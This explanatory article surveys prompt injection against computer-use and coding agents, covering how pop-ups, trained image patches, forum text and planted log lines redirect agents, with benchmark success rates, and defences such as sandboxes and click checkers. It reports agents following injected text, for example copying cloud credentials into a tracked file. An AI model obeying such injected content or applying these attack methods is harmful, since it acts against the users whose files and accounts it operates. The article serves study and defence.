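# Prompt injection through the screen and the terminal in computer-use agents, and the defences of window exclusion and abort keys

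## How an agent sees and operates a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through its graphical interface, reading screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both offer such agents, and people use them to test software or to work in programs that an agent can't operate any other way. The agent decides what to do based on what is on the screen, and much of that comes from strangers. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. Defences include window exclusion, which leaves a chosen window out of the screenshots while the person can still see it, and an abort key, which stops the agent immediately, whichever application is in front.

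Screen control is usually a last resort. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run in a terminal, a window for typed commands. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, it first tries a direct connection to the service, then a shell command, then a browser extension. It uses the screen only for native apps, phone simulators and other tools the other methods can't reach. Anthropic calls screen control the broadest and slowest of these methods. The breadth matters for security because a click can trigger anything the program under the pointer can do.

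### One turn of the loop

The model only takes in text and images and outputs text. A program around it, called the harness, takes screenshots, passes them to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's reference for developers who build their own harness, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available actions, 17 of them in the August 2026 version, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and scrolling. The model replies with a structured request, such as a left click at (512, 742) followed by a new screenshot. The harness performs the click, captures the screen and sends the screenshot back, and the model uses it to choose the next action. This repeats without the user's involvement until the model replies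 without requesting an action or the harness reaches its limit on rounds.

The click in this example is synthetic input, which means that software generates it. On a Mac, the harness needs the Screen Recording permission to capture the display and the Accessibility permission to click and type. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the guide to the equivalent feature of its coding agent Codex, distinguishes these macOS permissions from Codex's own app approvals. The permissions let Codex see and operate apps, and the approvals determine which apps. The agent's own software therefore seems to enforce the app-by-app limit, since macOS has already granted the access Codex needs to see and operate apps.

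The model can also return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure. During these steps, the agent relies on a view of the screen that may be out of date. Because a batch can complete a multistep operation in a single turn, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends having the model write a script, which can include loops and conditions, for the harness to run against the interface. This is efficient, but it can leave fewer points at which anyone looks at the screen.

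### The picture the model gets

The harness shrinks each screenshot before sending it. In Anthropic's documented example, a 16-inch MacBook Pro captures its screen at 3456×2234 pixels and Claude Code reduces that to roughly 1372×887. The odd-looking target follows from the way Anthropic budgets images. An image costs one token (the unit in which a model takes in its input) for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, and on the standard tier it has to satisfy

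⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ ≤ 1,568

with neither side longer than 1,568 pixels. The full capture would come to 124 × 80 = 9,920 patches. The reduced one comes to 49 × 32 = 1,568, exactly the budget, and keeps about one pixel in six.

The model gives click positions as coordinates in the reduced image, so the harness has to scale them back up or it will click in the wrong place. Here the factor is about 2.52, so a click at (686, 443) in the reduced image belongs at roughly (1728, 1116) in the original capture. Small text may also become unreadable when the image is reduced. Claude Code has no setting for the target size, so Anthropic advises users to enlarge the text in the app itself. In the developer version, the model can also request a zoom, which returns one region of the screen at full resolution.

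### Instructions and content in one context

At every step the model receives everything together. In the notation of *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting injections in screenshots, the agent's next action is

a_t = π(p, h_t, x_t)

where p is the prompt (the developer's standing instructions plus the user's request), h_t is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, x_t is the current screenshot, and π is the model. The attacker leaves p and h_t alone and swaps x_t for a version that looks much the same to a person but contains planted content.

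That content then stays in the model's context. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks, represents the context as a record to which the harness adds each action and the resulting observation. The model chooses all its later actions from this growing record, which can still include text from a page the agent left ten steps ago. Developers could trim the record, but Anthropic advises against removing old screenshots with its newest models because doing so invalidates the model's later reasoning in the history.

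*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where an application will later pick it up, without ever talking to the model. Injection through the screen is usually indirect. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs and a candidate who hides text in the CV telling the model to approve it.

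That title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old and largely solved problem in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from interpreting the input as an instruction. David C argues that no equivalent safeguard is possible in a language model, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. On this view, developers can make prompt injection rarer and less harmful but may never eliminate it.

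Developers wrap each stretch of a model's input in tags for its role, such as system, user or tool output. The tool tag is supposed to mean that the model may use the content but should never obey it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models distinguish roles by these tags, using probes, small classifiers that infer from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece of text. The probes tended to classify injected text as the role it imitated, whatever its actual tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

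Those measurements were made on text, so applying them to screenshots requires an inference. Screenshots look like the harder case, because a harness can label a web page and an email separately when they arrive as text, but a screenshot is a single image with one label, which has to cover the browser's address bar, a system dialog and a stranger's comment alike. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of agents on mobile phones, starts from the observation that these agents cannot reliably distinguish trusted parts of the interface from comments or profile biographies. Telling the model to ignore on-screen text would not solve the problem, because the model needs button labels and error messages to do its job. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly says that injection attacks exploit the readiness to take in content that makes these agents useful.

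Anthropic warns in its developer reference that "instructions on webpages or contained in images might override your instructions". The company trains its models to resist such instructions and scans screenshots for them, but still tells developers to keep the agent away from sensitive data and actions.

Security engineers would call the line between sources whose instructions the agent should follow and content it should treat only as information a trust boundary. There is little dispute about where that line should be. OpenAI tells developers to treat screen content as untrusted and says that text in a page, document or tool result cannot grant permission or override the user. But this rule describes how the system should behave, and a model may follow it more or less reliably.

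### Who can write on the screen, and what for

Many people can put text on someone else's screen. *LivePI* lists emails, group chats, local files, web pages, code repositories and responses from other online services as channels an attacker might use. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* adds mobile notifications and parts of images. Program output is another channel, since a program may print text from a downloaded file or a remote server. The attacker often needs no technical access. In *MIRAGE*, the attacker is an ordinary user of an app who writes where users normally write and changes nothing in the agent, the app or the phone.

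In the usual threat model, attackers can only influence what appears on the screen. *AgentHijack* (2026) limits them to one visible image region on a web page of their own. They cannot alter the user's request, the model or the harness, or run commands directly, so any attack has to work through the agent's normal cycle of screenshot and action.

Researchers differ on what other advantages they give the attacker. *AgentHijack* lets the attacker tune the image against the model under attack, which probably works better on openly available models than on closed ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition whose eight computer-use scenarios put the planted text in sidebars, adverts and similar places. The organisers concede that their set-up is easier for attackers than real conditions, because a real attacker sees little of the agent's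 conversation or tools and would have to find details such as email identifiers separately. Success rates from such tests may therefore overstate how often a blind first attempt would work. But an attacker who posts on a busy page can reach many agents over time, and needs only a few of them to comply.

Greshake and colleagues found that most of the usual aims of computer crime also apply to prompt injection: stealing data, committing fraud, gaining a foothold in the victim's system, spreading malware, producing false summaries, or making the tool useless. An attacker who targets a computer-use agent often wants it to take just one action, such as sending a file or approving a request. The agent may also finish the user's task, which makes the extra action easy to miss.

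### A sandboxed tool and a real desktop

The harm a successful injection can cause depends on what the agent can do. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and consider the worst that could happen. When Claude Code asks to use a terminal or code editor on a desktop, Anthropic warns in the approval prompt that this is equivalent to shell access, meaning the ability to run commands. For Finder, the Mac's file browser, it warns that the agent can read or write any file. An agent working in the user's own browser can act on pages where the user is already signed in, and OpenAI cautions that sites may treat its approved clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account.

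App approvals limit this, but imperfectly. Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the manual for the desktop version, notes that Claude may still affect an app the user has denied through actions in an app the user has allowed. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, a help page for its general office agent, gives the example of a link in the email program, which can open Chrome when clicked even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep the Chrome window out of Claude's view, but it cannot stop the link from opening. The screenshots are also a privacy risk, since they can include any private information visible in the apps Claude works with.

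The shell commands that Claude Code runs can have a much firmer boundary. When the sandbox is on, the operating system restricts these commands and any processes they start. By default, they can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and the first attempt to reach a new internet domain ordinarily needs approval. If an injected instruction leads the model to issue a command that would change a system file, the operating system blocks it, whether or not the model has noticed the injection.

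The sandbox is off by default and doesn't cover Claude's own file-editing tools. A command that fails inside the sandbox may run again outside it, with the user's approval in the default mode. The sandbox also restricts reading less than writing. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier version of the same documentation, commands can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories.

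Screen control on the user's own machine is not sandboxed the way shell commands can be. Anthropic says computer use has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Once the user has approved an app, the main protections against an injected instruction causing a harmful click in it are the model's training and the scan for injections, and Anthropic says neither is perfect. Codex also applies its sandbox settings to shell commands, but OpenAI warns that screen control can change apps and system state outside the project.

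This results from where the agent runs, which developers can change. Anthropic's developer reference calls for a sandboxed environment, and its sample version puts a Linux desktop inside a container, a sealed-off part of the machine with its own virtual display. OpenAI likewise recommends an isolated browser or virtual machine with a list of permitted sites and actions. An agent isolated this way can click on anything without touching the user's files. But people mostly want help with their own files and accounts, and any they bring into the isolated environment are exposed again, such as an email account signed in on the virtual machine.

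## How text on the screen redirects the agent

An injected instruction can do harm only after several steps. The browser has to display it, the harness has to capture it, and the model has to read it, treat it as something to do, and reply with an action that the harness can carry out. Even then, the action may not have the effect the attacker wanted. Most published tests give a single success rate, but they count success at different points in this sequence, so two figures of 90% can measure different things.

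### One attack, stage by stage

*AgentHijack*, the September 2026 study in which the attacker controls one image on a web page, measured several of these stages separately. In its main example, a user asks the agent to install tmux, a program for managing terminal sessions, and the agent opens a technical page that contains the attacker's image. The image is a trained visual patch with no written instruction. Software adjusted its pixels until a particular model responded to it with a particular command.

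The browser renders the patch among the page's ordinary text and pictures. The harness then takes a screenshot, and cropping or compression can already spoil the patch at this point. Next, the model takes in the screenshot along with the user's request and writes a reply. If the attack is working, the reply contains the attacker's command. The harness's parser, which turns the model's text into clicks and keystrokes, must then recognise the command as a valid action. Finally, the harness types it into a terminal, and the computer either does what the attacker wanted or doesn't. The paper writes this as

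y_t = M(I_t ⊕ δ, b, h_t),  a_t = P(y_t),  E_{t+1} = T(E_t, a_t)

where I_t is the screenshot, δ is the patch placed in it, b is the user's task and h_t is the history. The model M produces the text y_t, the parser P turns it into the action a_t, and T describes how that action changes the state of the computer from E_t to E_{t+1}. The study has one measure for each equation: whether y_t contains the target text, whether a_t is the target action, and whether the final state shows the intended consequence, such as a copied private key, an altered configuration file or a stopped service.

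An attack that uses readable text can fail at an extra stage, because a model can read an instruction correctly and still decline to follow it. A patch contains no written instruction for the model to refuse, so only tests with readable text can measure how often models refuse.

### Where 600 attacks stopped

The researchers combined 15 attacker goals with two web pages and four harmless user tasks to make 120 cases. They ran each case once on each of five publicly available models. In the 600 runs, the model produced the target text 507 times, the harness received a valid target action 282 times, and the attack had its intended effect 122 times.

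| Model | Target text produced | Valid action produced | Consequence achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS looks the most vulnerable of the models by the first measure and the safest by the last. The overall success rate of 20.3% also varies a lot between models, since Qwen3.5-4B alone accounts for 67 of the 122 successes.

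The reasons for failure differ too. Aguvis often surrounded the command with explanation or garbled it, so the parser couldn't use it. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page. The Qwen models sometimes drifted back to the user's task, and UI-TARS misclicked or repeated the same actions. Some commands parsed but failed because the wrong window was in front or the steps ran in the wrong order. The attacks mostly failed because the agents were clumsy rather than because they resisted the attacks, so a more capable agent might well be easier to exploit.

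Some of the 225 attacks lost between the text and action measures may have failed because the patch looked slightly different on the live page, rather than because of the parser. The paper describes the text measure as offline, meaning that it comes from stored screenshots, while the other two measures come from live runs.

The set-up also helped the attacker, because the researchers trained each patch on the model they then attacked, and all four user tasks already required the agent to open a terminal. But in a separate check, a patch produced its target text in 11 of 12 trials at the position used in training and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. An attacker who can't control the page layout would probably do much worse. In one successful attack, the agent copied the target file into the attacker's folder and then went back to installing tmux.

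### Plain text in pages and messages

Plain text is the simplest way to inject instructions, because the attacker only has to post a comment, send a message or share a file. Terminal output can also carry the instructions. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested plain-text injections on working copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, connected to a Linux virtual machine. Their attacker can write only where ordinary users can.

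In each example, the user asks the agent to find instructions online and carry them out, such as those for installing software. The researchers paired nine such tasks with 24 attacker goals, which included stealing files, damaging data and disabling services. They made four versions of each pair, for a total of 864 examples. In the main test, the agent starts on the page that contains the injected text. The researchers ran every example three times and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once.

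By that measure, attacks succeeded in 66.2% of examples against GPT-4o and 42.9% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer-use tool. The figure for Operator, OpenAI's agent of early 2025, was 7.6%. Operator had an injection detector and asked the user to confirm important actions. The researchers assumed that the user would stop the attack whenever the detector triggered or Operator asked for confirmation. When they simulated an inattentive user who approved everything, the figure rose to 30.9%.

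Liao and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether each agent had tried to do what the attacker asked. GPT-4o tried in 92.5% of examples. The gap between trying and succeeding was widest for stealing files, which takes several steps. No agent stole files on the forum or the file-sharing site, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in about half of the examples.

A follow-up study shows how that gap changes as agents improve. The researchers took 50 of the examples that had worked best and had agents begin the task from the start, so that they had to find the page themselves. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 25 of the 50. In the other 25, the agent never reached the page in 15 cases, tried to follow the injection but failed in seven, and ignored it in three. Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model, rarely got lost, and attacks on it succeeded in 38 of 46 examples (83%).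 Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 25 of 50, the same rate as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in all 25 failed attacks the model had identified the injection in its reasoning and kept to the user's task.

Attacks on the older agent failed mostly during navigation and execution, while those on Opus 4.6 failed because the model didn't treat the text as an instruction. The second kind of failure is more reassuring, since further gains in skill shouldn't undo it. However, these 50 examples are a selection of hard cases, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

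*OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) has fewer cases but covers more kinds of risk. Its 150 tasks in desktop applications include deliberate misuse by the user and unsafe mistakes by the model as well as prompt injection. It tested o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, and found all of them relatively vulnerable to static injections, which are written in advance and not revised in response to the agent. A language model scored the runs. Its F1 score against human judgements (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) was 0.76 for task accuracy and 0.79 for safety. Liao and colleagues object that an injection can mislead such a judge too, so *RedTeamCUA* uses scripts to check whether an attack has succeeded.

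### Pop-ups

Pop-ups were among the first ways of injecting text that researchers tested on screenshot agents. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024, presented at ACL 2025), Zhang, Yu and Yang inserted pop-ups into 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, and 72 from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, 92.7% of the attacked agents' actions in OSWorld and 73.1% in VisualWebArena were clicks on the pop-ups.

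These figures are shares of steps, not of tasks. The harness discarded the clicks, so they had no effect, but the agents got stuck. In OSWorld, no attacked agent completed more than 10% of its tasks. The attack cut the completion rate of GPT-4 Turbo, working from screenshots with numbered labels, from 52% to 8%.

The default attacker also knew what the user had asked for and could make the pop-up look relevant. The attack was weaker and much less predictable when the attacker had to guess the request from the rest of the screen. The click rate fell from 93.3% to 53.9% for GPT-4 Turbo working from plain screenshots in OSWorld, and from 62.1% to 8.0% for GPT-4o in VisualWebArena. The results for the default attack are therefore close to a worst case for 2024 models.

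*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by assuming an attacker who knows nothing about the user's request or the agent, and it followed attacks through to their consequences. Its 306 cases use imitations of five platforms. The injected text appears in pop-ups on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in ordinary messages on Messenger and in email. The benchmark distinguishes computer-use agents, which could also reach files and a command line, from browser-use agents, which worked only in web pages. Three language models voted on whether each attack had succeeded, and their verdicts matched human labels 95% of the time. The table gives the average success rate over three runs for four of the eight set-ups in the current version of the paper.

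| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The highest rates are 51% for computer use and 100% for browser use. Cao and colleagues credit the difference to Anthropic's training and to an additional layer of protection in its computer-use framework. This is plausible for the pop-ups, but the framework can't explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of agent ran different test cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on Messenger as a browser-use agent.

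How well the attack fits the user's task seems to matter a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised about two-thirds of the attacks on Booking.com and BBC News, but neither computer-use agent recognised more than 16% of those in email. On the email platform, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to messages and in 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending something, so the extra request stands out less. *RedTeamCUA* similarly reports its highest attack success rates in the chat service, where the agent may also trust a direct message more than a stranger's forum comment.

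*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026), the newest pop-up test, used pop-ups that imitate everyday website notices, such as a request to sign in, and never mention the harmful purpose. It measured how often the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, and completed the harmful step, such as typing into a false sign-in form or downloading a file. An undefended screenshot agent running on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, reached the page in 93.3% of runs and interacted with it in all of those. It completed the harmful step in 92.0% of runs, which include those where the pop-up started a download directly.

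Almost none of these pop-up attacks failed partway, while three-quarters of the attacks in *AgentHijack* failed after the model had produced the target text. This is probably because the pop-ups ask only for routine actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a field, whereas a terminal command has to be exact and entered in the right window.

### Images trained against the model

Pop-ups are conspicuous, and a website's owner may not allow them. *MIRAGE*, a June 2026 paper by Dai, Ma and colleagues, examines what an advertiser or merchant could do with only the picture they are entitled to supply. It is separate from the study of mobile phone agents with the same name mentioned earlier. The attacker controls only a region of about 300 by 300 pixels on the page, such as an advert or a product photo, and fills it with a natural-looking image trained to make the agent's next action the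 one the attacker chose.

The researchers tested the attack on 163 tasks from a collection of real web pages. They ran SeeAct, a research agent, with four open models and OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, with one. SeeAct first describes its next action and then matches it to an element on the page. Its models described the attacker's action in 95.0% to 98.3% of attempts and matched it to the right element in 70.2% to 97.2%. The rate for OpenClaw was 98.5%.

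Dai and colleagues also tested other carriers on the same tasks with the same target actions, which is the most direct comparison available. With OpenClaw, plain text in the same region succeeded in 30.7% or 44.2% of attempts, depending on the style of injection, and pop-ups succeeded in 25.2%. With SeeAct, neither carrier completed both steps in more than 27.0% of attempts. The researchers trained each image for about an hour with full access to the model but did no comparable tuning of the text and pop-ups, so the results don't show that trained images are the greater threat in practice. They acknowledge that the need for access limits the attack against closed models. The SeeAct results also cover only actions the model proposed on saved screenshots, not actions carried out on a live website.

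Trained images do have an advantage when someone is watching. Thirty participants compared pairs of screenshots, one from MIRAGE and one from another attack, and chose which looked malicious. They chose the MIRAGE screenshot in 22 of 300 comparisons, which shows that it is less noticeable than the alternatives. However, participants choosing between two images may have missed a good deal that a careful user would notice.

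The action a model proposes can differ greatly from the one the browser executes. Many web agents give the model a screenshot and a numbered list of page elements, and the model replies with the number of the element to click. These numbers can change when the page loads differently, so an attack trained to produce one fixed reply may get that reply while the browser clicks a product the attacker didn't intend. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) rescored two earlier image attacks by what the browser did, and neither succeeded in more than 17.4% of cases on average.

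Their own attack accounts for every step from page to browser action and averaged 91.9% over 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test site. Preparing it requires the agent's code and an open model, but afterwards the attacker controls only a single image, such as a product thumbnail. The losses in *AgentHijack* between the model's text and the final effect are therefore partly due to that particular attack. An attacker who designs for the later stages can avoid many of them, at least when the goal is a click in a browser.

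### Why hidden code doesn't reach a screenshot agent

Much of a web page's code never appears on the screen, such as comments, invisible elements, descriptions meant for screen readers, and the addresses behind links. Some browser agents read the code or a list of elements extracted from it, and an attacker can plant instructions for them there. An agent that works only from screenshots gets an image of the finished page, which doesn't contain any text the browser hasn't drawn. Cao and colleagues conclude that attacks through a page's code are ineffective against screenshot-based agents such as Anthropic's.

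Some agents in the pop-up study received text descriptions of the elements on the screen as well as the screenshot. When Zhang, Yu and Yang left the pop-up's hidden description empty, the click rate fell from 91.8% to 68.1% for GPT-4 Turbo in OSWorld and from 62.1% to 42.9% for GPT-4o in VisualWebArena. But GPT-4 Turbo clicked the pop-ups in 93.3% of steps when it had only plain screenshots, so removing the hidden text does not by itself prevent the attack.

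Hidden code can also take effect after the click. In the November 2026 test, the harmful address was in the code behind the button and didn't appear in the screenshot. The agent never read the address, but its click still opened the attacker's page or started the download. A defence that checks only the screenshot would also miss the address.

The screenshot can also contain things that the user doesn't notice. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues cite two reports from 2025. The browser company Brave described faint text that an AI browser picked up from screenshots, and the security firm Trail of Bits described instructions that appear only when software shrinks an image. Harnesses routinely shrink screenshots, so the model doesn't receive quite the same image that the user sees. An agent such as Claude Code, which uses the screen only as a last resort, can also receive text by routes that no screenshot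 would show.

### Obeying and misreading

An agent that clicks the wrong button hasn't necessarily obeyed anyone. It may simply have misread the screen. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, treat such errors as a security problem in their own right. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and misuses it because something has misled it. In the visual version, the model sees a screenshot s′ and chooses a click a that it intends for the element e_perceived. On the real display, that point belongs to another element, so that

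e_actual ≠ e_perceived

After a prompt injection, an agent may pursue someone else's goal even though it reads every word on the screen correctly. This differs from a misreading of the screen, where the agent still has the user's goal.

Liu and colleagues list three reasons an agent may click the wrong thing. The model may misjudge where a button is, even without an attacker. A compromised harness may alter the screenshot before passing it to the model. The screen may also change between the screenshot and the click, which is a particular risk when the harness runs several actions from one reply. The researchers demonstrated the altered screenshot on a mock security dashboard, where the compromised harness made two buttons appear to have swapped places. The agent tried to acknowledge an alert but pressed the button for resetting an administrator's credentials. This attacker has far more power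 than the ones above, who can only put content on the screen, but the resulting log would look like an ordinary misclick.

It is less clear how common ordinary misclicks are. Liu and colleagues write that 56.7% of computer-use actions miss their target, citing *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark that compares screen control with direct software tools. But its results tables give task completion rates, such as 40.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet using only the screen. The 56.7% therefore looks more like a rate of failed tasks, and an agent can fail a task for many reasons besides misclicks.

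Better evidence comes from a May 2026 benchmark by Sun, Zhu and colleagues, also named *AgentHijack* but unrelated to the September study. They added everyday, non-hostile disturbances to OSWorld tasks, including pop-ups, changes of screen resolution and overlapping windows. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 24.2% of the tasks on an undisturbed screen, 10.3% with pop-ups and 11.7% after a change of resolution. It sometimes clicked on a pop-up even when the button it needed was in full view. All the agents tested were weak, so the size of the effect may differ for stronger agents.

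One variation in the 2024 pop-up study suggests that the agents were mostly obeying the pop-ups rather than just being distracted by them. When the pop-up's text directed the agent to a random point on the screen, GPT-4 Turbo working from plain screenshots clicked the pop-up in only 11.8% of steps, down from 93.3%. It still completed just 2% of its tasks, compared with 18% when there were no pop-ups. It was probably following the text's directions to other points on the screen.

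An attacker can also cause misreading on purpose. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026), the attacker adds an icon that contains no instruction but draws the agent's click away from its target. Larger general-purpose models mostly resisted this better than smaller ones, but size didn't reliably help models specialised for operating interfaces, possibly because they rely heavily on the shapes and positions of icons. Trained patches are harder to classify, because the model produces the attacker's command without reading an instruction or mistaking one button for another.

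Liu and colleagues built a checker that runs outside the agent and examines each click before the harness carries it out. It compares the area around the click with reference images of permitted and restricted buttons, and the model's stated reasoning with examples of acceptable and dangerous intentions. On 260 real screenshots with simulated misclicks, the best combination of the two comparisons caught 87.4% of the wrong clicks and blocked 11.2% of the correct ones. Nearly all of that performance came from the image comparison.

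Another 20 hand-made scenarios used neutral buttons such as "Send", and only the model's stated reasoning showed whether the click was harmful. Half of the clicks were harmful. The reasoning part caught all of these and let every safe click through, while the image part caught none of them. However, 20 scenarios is a small test. Both parts check only clicks, so they would miss a harmful command that the agent types into a terminal.

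## Why terminal output is a special case

A terminal window shows both the commands a person types and the text that programs print. A program called a shell runs each typed line. The terminal displays text in the order it arrives, without marking whether it came from the shell, a program the shell started or a file that such a program printed.

### Two routes to the model

Terminal text can reach a model as text or as part of a screenshot. Suppose a shop's website logs failed searches, and a visitor looks for something the shop doesn't sell. The log gains this line:

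10:42:07 ERROR search failed: "green teapots"

The website's software wrote the time and the error, and the visitor wrote the words in quotation marks. The owner then asks an agent to find out why searches are failing.

The agent can have the harness run a command that prints the end of the log, even when no terminal window is open. The harness captures the output and adds it to the model's context as text, labelled as coming from a tool. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on securing coding agents, describes this route and notes that error messages return to the model the same way.

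The owner may instead have a terminal open that shows the log as it grows, while the agent tests the shop in a browser beside it. The agent's next screenshot then includes the visitor's words as pixels, although the agent never asked for the log. The contents of a downloaded file can also reach the agent by either route, because one short command prints them in a terminal.

An agent that reads terminal output as text receives the exact characters, including formatting codes that a terminal would act on but never display. A screenshot shows only the lines visible at that moment, usually at reduced size and with the formatting already applied. It also lacks the separate label that the log has when it is passed as text.

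Conductor's *Bug Fixes, Claude can now read your terminal* (2026) announced a tool that lets Claude read the user's own terminal. With this tool, the output of commands the user ran, not just those the agent ran, can presumably reach the model as text.

### Text from many sources

*MetaPI* (2026) turns existing agent benchmarks into injection tests, so it has to specify which terminal text an attacker could have written. For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it counts third-party text that the task makes the agent read from files. It excludes the shell's prompt, the codes that report whether a command succeeded, and any file the agent wrote. This is a sensible trust boundary, but the benchmark's designers can draw it because they know where everything in a task came from. The model receives only a stream of characters, and a program can print a line that looks exactly like one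 from the shell.

An attacker can get text into a log without access to the computer. Shah (2026) points out in *LogJack* that when a user's input causes an error, the application typically logs that input. To test how models respond to such text, Shah planted 32 attacks in realistic cloud logs, error reports and build output, and gave eight models tools to read this material and run commands. The test harness intercepted the commands, so none ran.

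Each model faced each attack five times, for a total of 160 trials. The first column of figures below gives the attack success rate, defined here as the share of trials in which the model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The second gives the same rate when the model was prompted to report its findings without fixing anything. The third gives the share of 50 trials with harmless logs in which the model tried a dangerous command.

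| Model | Planted command issued | Same, told only to report | Dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0.0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0.0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

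Llama's results on harmless logs suggest that it tends to act on any proposal in a log, so an attacker only has to plant one. Devstral's justification for one planted command was that the solution was documented in the logs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, but it tried other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the trials with harmless logs, so the planted text may still have influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 tried dangerous commands about as often with harmless logs (18%) as with attacks (15.6%), so its results show no sign of such influence. Commands were classified as dangerous by simple pattern matching, so some of them may have been ordinary repairs.

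Shah didn't test any commercial debugging agents, and describes the results as an upper bound for agents with more limited tools. The log format seems to help the attacker. Google's injection filter caught none of the 32 attacks and Microsoft's caught one, but both detected the same attacks once Shah removed the log formatting around them.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work entirely through shell commands. Attacks used instructions planted in terminal output, files, file names and archives, and succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. This figure covers all of these locations, so it doesn't show how risky terminal output is by itself. In one example, GPT-4o-mini was supposed to remove weak cryptography from a project, and the output of its first command included a false notice about a mandatory security review. The agent read the stored cloud credentials, copied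 them into a version-controlled file and returned to the task.

GPT-5 often made a similar mistake. Nguyen and colleagues report that it tended to treat planted instructions as prerequisites for the user's task and carry out both, and that it completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

An attack can also be a false error message. In some runs, a planted message about a missing file or malformed input led the agent to stop working, which may be all the attacker wants.

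### Typing in a terminal

A line typed into a terminal can start any program the user is allowed to run, while a button does what the program's developers designed it to do. *Authority Is Not a String* calls running shell commands the broadest thing a coding agent can do. An unrestricted command can read secrets, contact other computers, install software or rewrite a project's history, all with the user's privileges. This is why Anthropic's shell-access warning covers terminals and code editors such as VS Code, which have a built-in terminal.

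Even one command can be hard to assess. *MetaPI* notes that a single line can read one file and write another, and that a command can use a value from an earlier command's output even though the agent never typed that value. A reviewer who looks at each command separately could miss the connection.

A coding agent usually has a command tool, so it doesn't need to type into a terminal window. The harness applies its approval rules to commands sent through the tool, and runs them in its sandbox if the sandbox is on. A command typed into a separate terminal window goes straight to the shell, as if the user had typed it. OpenAI doesn't let Codex operate terminal apps, or Codex itself, because this could bypass Codex's security policies.

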